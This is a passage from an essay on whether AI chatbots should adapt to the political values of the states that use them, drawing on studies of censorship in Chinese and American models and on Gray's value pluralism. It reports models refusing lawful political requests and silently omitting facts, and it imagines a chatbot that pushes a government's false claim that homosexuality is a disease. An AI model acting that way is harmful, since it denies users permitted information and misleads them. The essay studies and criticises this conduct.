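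OpenAI officials told Semafor that the version was for the country's government to use. Unnamed sources familiar with the project said that it would accommodate the UAE's political outlook and speech restrictions, and one who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This is evidence of what the UAE wanted, which may differ from what OpenAI agreed to build. Albergotti also wrote that the parties were still working out the details, and that the version "may come with content restrictions". The public in the UAE would continue to get the global ChatGPT, with notices where Emirati law restricted an answer.

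It is still unclear whether the government version exists. In July 2026 Inception42, a G42 company, launched Seraj, an Arabic model it had developed with Microsoft from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Zawya's *Inception42 launches ‘Seraj’, a gamechanger in advancing Arabic AI*, which reproduces the company's announcement, says the developers trained the model further on Arabic material about subjects including language, culture and safety. The announcement does not connect Seraj with the version Semafor described.

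Abu Dhabi and OpenAI signed several more agreements in November. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) describes a five-year deal with Inception42 to spread OpenAI's Frontier platform through government, business and education. Another project converts regulations into machine-readable form so that OpenAI's models can help officials check permit applications, starting with a pilot on food imports. Two days later, *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, quoted an OpenAI policy official on the partnership's work in energy, government and investment. Neither article mentions a version of ChatGPT with a local political line, and neither OpenAI nor G42 seems to have announced releasing or abandoning one.

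OpenAI (2025) presented its partnerships with governments as a way to spread "democratic AI", which it said includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control. The UAE was the first partner, and OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* calls the programme "rooted in democratic values". The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies that does not allow political parties. A chatbot that repeated the monarchy's official positions to every civil servant would be much harder to reconcile with OpenAI's description than software that checks food permits, which gives such a government little extra control over its people.

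### What China, the United States and the European Union require

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote Article 4, which requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". The official list of these values includes democracy and freedom as well as patriotism and harmony, so it gives a company little guidance by itself. The same article gives more useful guidance by forbidding content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity.

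Article 17 of the Measures requires services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. Article 2 limits the Measures to services for the public in mainland China and exempts companies that develop models without offering them to that public, so Pan and Xu's statement that the Measures require government approval for all models from China is too broad. In principle, a Chinese company could train a different version for customers abroad.

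Later rules are more specific. Under technical guidance from 2024, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it is supposed to refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it is supposed to answer. A company therefore cannot comply by refusing to discuss China at all. A national standard based on this guidance took effect in November 2025, and providers have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025. Pan and Xu report that in an enforcement campaign from April to July 2025, the regulator made companies strengthen their filters against politically sensitive material.

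The American rule covers much less, applying only to language models bought by federal agencies. President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires these models to meet two principles. The first, truthfulness, includes admitting uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma, a classification many Americans would call partisan.

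In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies in new guidance to write the principles into their contracts. Companies can do much to comply by disclosing their system prompts or rules of behaviour, and they may sell any model to private customers. But a company that does not want to maintain two versions may give everyone the one it built for the government. Ball and Hackemann treat the administration's pressure on AI companies as a sign that political influence over models extends beyond authoritarian states, although they think the American constitution would probably prevent an outright censorship mandate.

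The European Union's AI Act of 2024 aims to protect health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, including democracy and the rule of law (Article 1). It applies to companies anywhere in the world that put AI systems on the European market. The act bans practices such as certain kinds of social scoring and manipulation that causes significant harm. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include risks to fundamental rights. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The main rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, do not yet apply.

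The act doesn't specify what a chatbot should say about a king or a ruling party. But the Charter protects both freedom of religion and freedom from discrimination, which conflict when, for example, a Catholic school rejects a gay teacher. A developer who wants a chatbot to respect both still has to decide how it should respond when the school's head asks for help with a job advertisement.

### Do models from authoritarian countries give more authoritarian answers?

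Einwiller and colleagues tested models from China, the EU, Russia and the United States in English for a combination of attitudes studied in psychology: submission to authority, support for harming people whom authorities condemn, and strong attachment to traditional norms. The models first rated their agreement with statements from 15 questionnaires, such as one that law and order is preferable to more civil rights, and then discussed the same statements in their own words. Next, they said what they would do in 120 short scenarios. Finally, they responded to 1,000 realistic requests on political subjects, such as one for a policy statement on Saudi Arabia's politics.

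All the models agreed with a substantial share of the authoritarian statements in the questionnaires, but they expressed such views in fewer than 8 percent of replies to the realistic requests. When the models answered the questionnaires in their own words, the estimated rates of authoritarian answers did not follow national lines:

| Origin | Models | Lowest rate (%) | Highest rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
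| China | 2 | 16.7 (DeepSeek V3.2) | 40.0 (Qwen3) |
| EU | 2 | 20.0 (Mistral Large) | 52.1 (EuroLLM) |
| Russia | 4 | 15.1 (YandexGPT 5) | 79.0 (GigaChat) |
| United States | 9 | 21.4 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 52.4 (Grok 4.1) |

Einwiller and colleagues conclude that a model's origin does not predict how authoritarian its answers are. This is reasonable for the models they tested, but there is little evidence for a general rule. The sample includes only two Chinese models, and five of the nine American ones belong to one family, Olmo. Two of the four Russian models are adaptations of Qwen, a Chinese model, so their origin is debatable.

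The rates in the table are also uncertain, because three other language models judged the answers. In a check against human annotators, these judges caught only 38 percent of the authoritarian answers and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the rest. Einwiller and colleagues corrected for this with the formula

true rate = (flagged rate − 0.03) / (0.38 − 0.03).

For example, if the judges flag 10 percent of a model's answers, the estimated true rate is 0.07 / 0.35, or 20 percent. The correction is sensible, but it multiplies any error in the flagged rate by almost three. GigaChat's true rate could be from about 52 to 100 percent, and DeepSeek's from 7 to 36. With so few models and such wide margins, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference between countries. Einwiller and colleagues cite an earlier study by Maarten Buyl and colleagues, which found that models from authoritarian countries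 did reflect more authoritarian opinions.

### Which political requests do models refuse?

Studies of refusals find much clearer differences between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics and repeated each question in 100 separate conversations. They drew many of the questions from subjects the Chinese government had censored on social media or Wikipedia. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek 36, Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10. None of the five American models refused more than 3 percent.

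The models differed in accuracy as well as in how often they refused to answer. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

Chinese models refused somewhat more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If censored Chinese training text were the only cause of the gap between the two groups, Chinese models should have refused much more often in Chinese. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, so poor technology cannot explain all of it either. Pan and Xu think regulation is an important factor but say their study cannot prove it. ChatGLM's low refusal rate fits their explanation,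 because they used a version older than the 2023 Measures, but this is a single model.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a more revealing test. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Kimi, a Chinese model, gave a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but declined when the request named Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels. The table shows how often models refused requests in English.

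| Developers | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The requests were otherwise identical, so general caution about politics cannot explain why the Chinese models refused so many more of the ones about China. The American models also refused requests about China more often, but much less often than the Chinese models did.

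Liu and colleagues also compared requests to express an opinion with requests to organise other people. The Chinese models refused 42 percent of requests to criticise a government but 54 percent of requests to mobilise people in its support. Earlier researchers found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated a good deal of criticism and concentrated on posts that could bring people together, and even a rally for the government can worry officials who did not arrange it.

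The result was weaker in Chinese, where the gap between requests about China and those about a foreign country fell from 62 percentage points to about 20. This was partly because models more often avoided the request without openly refusing, for instance by recommending an official complaints office. Such replies, which an auditor who counted only open refusals would miss, made up 23 percent of political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English.

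Liu and colleagues found no reliable difference between Chinese and American models in the gap between their refusal rates for political and other harmful requests. The gap was 18.4 points larger for the Chinese models, but about a quarter of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four produce a difference at least this large. Like Pan and Xu, they do not claim to have shown that regulation causes the refusals.

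American models sometimes apply other governments' restrictions too. Osmonbekov reports a test by the Oversight Board, the independent body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. Its researchers, working from Australia, asked ten models, most of them American, to write political criticism. The models refused 34 percent of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent of requests about five freer ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced all five protest flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so developers can evidently avoid this pattern.

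Laws against insulting the king appeared in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nearly all its refusals about Thailand and Cambodia. A user in Australia is not subject to Thailand's law, so the law does not explain the refusals. The model may have learned from its training that insulting the king is illegal there, and treated a foreign prohibition as a reason to refuse.

For *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from China, Russia and Western countries about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Every model sometimes refused to answer or left out information, but mostly in ways that suited its developer's domestic audience.

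### Why answers and refusals can point in different directions

A model can reject every authoritarian statement in a questionnaire and still refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. The questionnaires in AuAu mostly cover general attitudes to authority, punishment and tradition. China's Measures do not, for example, require a chatbot to say that children should obey their parents. The refusal studies cover particular people, places and events, which are what censors care about.

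Models probably also acquire general attitudes and refusals at different stages. Developers in every country train on much of the same public text and try to produce a similar helpful assistant, so their models may well agree about law and order. A company that has to block certain subjects can add refusals later, through further training or a filter, without changing what the model says about anything else.

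Scoring models by their rate of authoritarian answers can make a censored model look more liberal than an uncensored one. Suppose two models each receive 100 political requests. The first refuses 40 and gives 1 authoritarian answer, while the second refuses none and gives 3. If refusals count toward the total, the first model scores 1 percent and the second 3 percent, even though the second will give more help to a user asking about a banned protest.

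The language of the test also matters. AuAu used only English, so it could miss differences in how a model answers in other languages. In the Nature study that Osmonbekov describes, raters compared each model's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus.

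If the version of ChatGPT that Semafor described ever appears, a general questionnaire about authority would therefore be a poor test of whether it follows the monarchy's line. An auditor would need to ask specifically about the UAE, in Arabic, and compare the answers with those about other monarchies. She would also need access to the version that Emirati officials use, because the global ChatGPT could pass the test even if theirs would fail.

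## What peaceful coexistence would ask of AI systems

An audit might show that an Emirati version of ChatGPT repeats the monarchy's official positions, but not whether OpenAI should have agreed to build it. People who believe in one best regime can say that AI systems should support its values everywhere. The question is harder under Gray's theory, in which some non-liberal regimes have as much right to rule as liberal ones.

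### Who has applied value pluralism to AI?

"Alignment" usually means making AI systems act on human intentions or values. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues object that much work on alignment rests on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would agree on one ethics. The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind but write in their own names, would rather start by asking "How can we live together?"

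They want communities to shape the rules of the AI systems they use. They want many overlapping authorities, from users to regulators, to share decisions. They also want systems to know more about their surroundings and to keep learning from feedback. An assistant for comedy writers could then risk a joke that would be out of place in technical support. The company that supplies the underlying model would keep some basic safety rules.

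This is close to Gray's preference for coexistence over consensus, although Leibo and colleagues cite Mouffe, Walzer and Williams rather than Gray. They differ from him about universal evils. Gray thinks torture is an evil for everyone, while they treat even the condemnation of war crimes as a norm that people have constructed and defend for practical reasons. Gray could agree with the commenter who wrote, in reply to a version of the essay they published on an online forum, that some practices are simply moral atrocities and that it would be wrong to compromise with communities that value them.

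They respond to the charge of relativism by saying that we can rigorously study which institutions keep conflict under control. This doesn't answer it, because a government may control conflict by frightening a minority into silence. They even list coercion among the things that hold a society together. Their framework may explain order, but it needs something like Gray's minimum conditions or Horton's exclusion of threats to distinguish legitimate order from tyranny.

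Another commenter thought the essay misunderstood "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The commenter took this to mean that the AI would act only where people's wishes agree and would not force agreement on anyone. The essay's authors replied that whoever works out where wishes agree will do so from inside one culture. That is a good practical warning, but it does not show that wishes never agree, since few people anywhere want to starve. A third commenter expected AI to escape human control within years and thought the essay was beside the point. Modus vivendi cannot address that worry, because it assumes that people still control the systems they are bargaining about.

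In *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, Gardels argues more directly from plural values. He says no conception of the good life suits all times, places and peoples, so aligning AI with universal values must mean recognising particular ones. He reports Chinese AI entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee's remark that different cultures will censor different things: criticism of the Party in China, sensitive speech about race and gender in the West, and blasphemy in the Islamic world. The comparison is misleading because a ban on criticising the Party protects the people who imposed it, while a ban on blasphemy protects something many believers hold sacred.

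Gardels had talked with Gray about modus vivendi, so Gray may have influenced Gardels's argument about AI. That is an inference, and the essay does not mention Gray.

Gray's recent writing on AI draws on his pluralism but not on his political theory. In *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, a review of a biography of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, Gray asks whether a society would be better or worse if assisted dying became normal. He says AI cannot settle this because "conflicts of values are not technically soluble problems". He directs the point against technocrats, and does not seem to have said how AI systems should treat different regimes. Any account of what modus vivendi would require of AI is therefore an inference from his theory.

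### Three designs

A company could give its AI systems one set of values worldwide. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) proposes choosing them fairly by asking what principles free and equal people could reasonably agree on for AI while keeping their different values. This is close to Rawls's approach, and Gray would object that people who reject equality will not accept its starting point. *Positive Alignment* (2026) warns that a single doctrine would spread one culture's dominance on a huge scale, though it adds that pluralism need not mean relativism.

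Alternatively, each state could set the values through an AI constitution, a written set of principles that developers train a model to follow. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) suggest how a democracy might do this, with Denmark as their example. They fear that a country without its own constitution for AI will get the values of foreign companies. In their proposal, citizens suggest and challenge provisions, and a committee of citizens and developers decides.

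A Danish constitution could start from a 2016 survey in which 300,000 Danes put the welfare society, freedom, trust, equality before the law and gender equality at the top of their values. It could also borrow from professional codes, such as those of doctors and journalists. Every provision would have to meet the minimum standards set by Danish and European law.

The committee would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A ban on helping torturers would be settled, since Beltoft and colleagues treat commitments based on human rights as fixed. Whether a chatbot should draw the Prophet Muhammad would be contested if Danes might never agree on it. The constitution could contain a majority text that allows the drawings and a minority text of equal standing that does not. A public library might use the first and a Muslim school the second. An underdetermined provision would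 leave a question open until someone knows where and how the model will be used.

This is an attractive way to record lasting disagreement, but Denmark is an easy case. Beltoft and colleagues tested the process in a simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half developers and half citizens chosen by lot. When at most 55 percent of citizens were trying to get harmful provisions adopted, at most a tenth of the adopted provisions were harmful in at least 95 percent of runs. But the simulation assumed that all the developers were honest.

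Their own numbers suggest what would happen if an authoritarian government gave the 25 developer seats to loyal officials. A dishonest member votes for a harmful provision 95 percent of the time, an honest one does so by mistake 15 percent of the time, and 25 votes are enough to pass it. If every citizen on the committee were honest, a harmful provision would still get an average of

25 × 0.95 + 25 × 0.15 = 27.5 votes,

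so it would usually pass.

The third design lets users or communities choose. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes two relevant versions. A "steerable" system adapts its answers to stated facts about the user, such as her religion. A system with "Overton pluralism" presents the whole range of reasonable answers and lets her choose.

Some proposals combine the designs. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, suggests that public bodies write a shared set of rules for models with a worldwide reach, and that each place then adds "local overlays". He doubts that people in different countries would recognise a single global settlement as theirs. It is hard to decide which rules should apply when an overlay contradicts the shared set. If the overlay always takes priority, each state in effect governs the models itself.

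### How the designs meet the historical tests

The religious settlements suggest checking whether people can leave, who decides which rules apply to them, what happens in mixed cases, who is left out, and whether any outsider can enforce the terms.

| Test | One set worldwide | Set by each state | Chosen by users or communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | Use another company's system | Use a foreign system, if the state allows it | Change the settings |
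| Membership | No decision needed | Depends on location, nationality or language | Someone must decide who belongs |
| Mixed cases | The same rules for everyone | Two states' rules may conflict | Two communities' rules may conflict |
| Excluded groups | People the company overlooks | Minorities without a state behind them | People without an organised community |
| Outside guarantee | The company's home government | The company or other states | The state or the company |

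Leaving a chatbot is much easier than leaving a state church was in 1570, when the Calvinist weaver had to sell his house. A user who dislikes one chatbot can open another in a minute. A state-controlled chatbot therefore does less harm than a state church did, as long as people can use its rivals. But China blocks many of those rivals, and an Emirati civil servant may have no say in which system her ministry uses. Ball and Hackemann want many competing models partly because no single model is ever likely to be neutral.

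AI systems can wrongly treat people as members of a community without anyone intending it. Even American models tend to give more pro-Beijing answers in Chinese, so a Chinese speaker in Vancouver is already under a sort of personal law she never chose. A steerable system could do worse by guessing people's religion from their names. An atheist named Muhammad should be able to get a secular answer without having to prove that he doesn't believe.

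Suppose a Danish aid worker and a Ugandan nurse use a Danish model to write a leaflet about HIV for gay men in Kampala. Beltoft and colleagues would leave conflicts between legal systems open and require only that the model act lawfully wherever it is used. This rule is sensible for data protection, but here it could subject a Danish model to Uganda's restrictions. The model could still help if the constitution's human rights provisions took priority, but it would then break the lawfulness rule.

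Gay Ugandans are in a position like that of the Anabaptists, who had no prince to bargain for them. The minority texts in an AI constitution may not help them, because a provision counts as contested only if a constituency disputes it, not just individuals. A government can make a minority look like a few isolated individuals by banning its organisations. In 2022 Ugandan officials shut down Sexual Minorities Uganda, the best-known organisation that could have spoken for gay Ugandans as a constituency.

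No treaty like that of 1648 lets one state complain about how another's chatbots treat minorities. The main guarantee at present is a promise from the company, which wants the government's business. The negotiators in 1648 protected worship as it had been on a fixed date. A published, dated rule-set might be useful in the same way, because auditors could check what had changed since. Abiri recommends public change logs and advance notice of important changes, for both private and government systems.

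### A student asks about homosexuality

Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 punishes gay sex with life imprisonment and the "promotion" of homosexuality with up to twenty years. Suppose the government says the ban on promotion covers chatbots, and Brian, a student in Kampala, asks one whether being gay is an illness and which countries let two men marry.

A full answer would tell him that the World Health Organization removed homosexuality from its list of diseases in 1990, and that South Africa is among the countries where two men can marry. A chatbot that must comply with the government's order could respond in three other ways.

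The AI system could refuse openly and tell Brian that Ugandan law restricts information about the medical and legal status of homosexuality. He still wouldn't know whether he was ill, but he would know that an answer exists and could look for it elsewhere. He would also be warned that the subject is dangerous. A refusal without a reason is less useful, because he might blame a technical fault or the company's prudishness.

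The chatbot could instead silently leave things out. It might give Brian a general account of marriage law around the world that never mentions same-sex couples, and he could easily conclude that there was nothing more to know. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that genuine conflicts of value should be visible to people who are deliberating. An open refusal at least shows Brian that there is a conflict, though it doesn't tell him what the other side thinks.

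The worst response would be to promote the government's line, for example by telling Brian that homosexuality is a foreign disease and that treatment can cure it. This would add a false belief to the gap in his knowledge, and might lead him to submit to a harmful "cure."

Value pluralism does not excuse this answer, because it is a theory about goods, not medical facts. A government could claim that its idea of marriage is part of a worthwhile way of life, but this gives it no authority to decide what causes disease. Leibo and colleagues would find this harder to argue, because they reject the usual distinction between fact and opinion and think that standards of evidence depend on culture as much as other norms do. On this point, Gray's theory protects Brian better than theirs does.

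If a company applied one set of liberal values worldwide, Brian would get the full answer until the government blocked the service. He might then have only a local chatbot that repeated the official line, so the company could reasonably decide that a partial answer with a notice was better for him than no service. But a single set of rules might not be liberal. Ball and Hackemann point out that adapting models to each region costs money, so companies may apply the strictest government's rules to everybody. A student in Copenhagen could then lose access to the same information as Brian.

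If communities chose the values, Brian's church might offer a chatbot that taught that gay sex is a sin. Gray could accept this as part of a way of life, and so could most liberals, as long as Brian could also use another chatbot. But his parents might control the family's account, and the law against promotion would still apply to every other chatbot in the country. Letting communities choose would therefore do little for Brian unless the state also permitted the kind of chatbot he needs.

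Brian's question could also be used against him if the company stores it and the police can demand a copy, so asking may put him in danger even if the answer is full and accurate. For someone like him, rules about storing and sharing questions may matter as much as rules about how the AI answers them.

In 2006 Google launched a censored search engine in China that told users when it had removed results. In 2010 it stopped censoring and redirected users to its Hong Kong site, which the Chinese government later blocked. The notices show that a company can sometimes comply with censorship without hiding it, though Chinese users still could not see the removed results, and the arrangement lasted only four years.

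### Does adaptation respect societies or only their governments?

Uganda is a good test of the argument for adaptation because the restriction is popular. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 96 percent of Ugandans said society should not accept homosexuality. Ugandans also elected the parliament that passed the law. If an American company overrules them, it puts its own ranking of values above theirs. Abiri thinks good procedures can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify its executives having such power over public speech.

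But a popular law can wrong the people it targets. *Justice After Identity* (2026) notes that a system can reflect the values of a majority while placing serious burdens on minorities, and that people disagree within cultures as well as between them. LaCroix argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to align it. A chatbot that tells Brian he is ill may be well aligned with the Ugandan government's aims and badly aligned with Brian's. The chatbot also affects people who never use it, such as a gay man whose neighbours ask it about him.

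Elsewhere, it is difficult to know whether a government speaks for most of its people. Emiratis, for example, cannot vote for a party that would relax the restrictions on speech. Public acceptance is also weaker evidence than it looks. Abiri cites a study in China in which people saw online censorship as more legitimate when it followed legal forms, even without independent courts or guaranteed rights. Their acceptance may have been sincere, but Williams would ask how far censorship had produced it.

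Ball and Hackemann make the most practical objection to adaptation. The methods that stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from describing a massacre, so research that makes models more obedient also helps censors. They do not want that research to end, because unsafe models can do great harm.

Even on the strictest definition, they count two things as misuse. The first is violating internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression and access to information. This standard goes well beyond Gray's minimum and would probably rule out Singapore's controls on speech as well as Uganda's. The second is using a model to serve a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see what has happened or do anything about it. Gray has more reason to accept this second test, which would rule out a chatbot that secretly promoted a monarchy's line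 but not one that openly followed a law most people supported.

All of this matters even though governments can ban the models they dislike, an objection that Ball and Hackemann consider themselves. Brian would notice a ban because he could not open ChatGPT, but he would not know if ChatGPT had left something out.

The case for adaptation is therefore strongest when a chatbot follows local customs or explains a local moral view as one that people there hold. It is much weaker when the chatbot hides facts, and weakest when users have no other system to turn to. But a company that refuses to adapt at all may leave people like Brian worse off, because the government can replace its product with a more compliant one.

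### Are OpenAI's limits liberal values?

OpenAI's worldwide limits rule out persecution, mass surveillance and undermining people's autonomy or civic participation. If these limits are only minimum conditions, a non-liberal government has no good reason to object to them. But if they are liberal values, OpenAI is claiming that liberalism has the universal authority Gray denies.

The ban on persecution is clearly a minimum condition, because Gray's list of evils includes religious persecution and the suppression of minorities. It would forbid a model from searching Ugandans' messages for signs that they are gay. Whether a ban on mass surveillance is also a minimum condition is less clear, because governments disagree about how much surveillance public safety requires. But a system that watched everyone in order to find dissidents would fall under the ban on persecution.

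"Autonomy" could mean questioning the way of life one grew up in and choosing for oneself, as a liberal like Crowder wants people to do. Many nuns and Hutterites do not value this, and a worldwide duty to promote it would rest on a liberal value. But "undermining autonomy" can also mean deceiving or pressuring people so that they no longer act on their own judgement. A nun who has given up most of her choices can still object if a machine lies to her. On this narrower reading, the limit would forbid giving Brian the false medical answer without requiring a chatbot to encourage anyone to leave their religion.

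The limit on eroding civic participation has the opposite weakness. Gray's minimum includes representative bodies and a removable government, so he could accept this limit. But a company can erode participation only where some exists. In a state without parties, a chatbot that refuses to explain how to found one arguably leaves participation as it was. The limit could therefore restrict a company more in Denmark than in the UAE, where people have far fewer ways to take part in politics.

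So the limits can pass as minimum conditions if they are read narrowly, but OpenAI decides how to read them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recommends that people with a stake in AI systems negotiate general standards for how the systems should behave, without having to agree on every detail of how developers build them. This would suit a modus vivendi. For instance, governments with opposed values might all agree that a foreign chatbot must not spy on their officials, and some might accept a wider ban on spying to secure that protection.

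### Where the precedents fail

In the sixteenth century, each ruler usually upheld one church, whereas a single AI company can supply a liberal democracy, a monarchy and a one-party state at the same time. Having many customers gives the company some power to resist any one government, because a government that wants the best model may accept terms it dislikes. It also gives the company a reason to avoid offending any of them. *Justice After Identity* warns that models may give safe, abstract answers that leave out whose interests must give way. If every government had a veto, Brian and the student in Copenhagen might both get an unhelpful answer about respecting many perspectives.

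Models also cross borders more easily than preachers did. A duke could turn a Calvinist minister back at the frontier, but he could not have checked every book for sentences a Calvinist had influenced. A developer in Nairobi who builds on a Chinese model may unknowingly import its refusals, and American models have applied Thailand's law on insulting the king to requests from Australia. Territorial rules for chatbots therefore cannot confine a state's restrictions to its territory.

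Changes to AI systems are also harder to see. A company can change a system prompt overnight, and users may never find out, whereas the weaver would have noticed a new minister in the pulpit when Heidelberg became Lutheran in 1576.

Governments today have some reason to bargain for people living under other rulers, though less than the German princes had. Ugandan parents in Copenhagen may want a chatbot that respects their religion when it talks to their children, and Danes working in Kampala may want to know when a chatbot is withholding something. Denmark could allow the parents' chatbot in return for open notices in Uganda when information is withheld. This bargain would not get Brian his answer, and the Ugandan government might refuse it, but neither side would have to accept the other's view of homosexuality.
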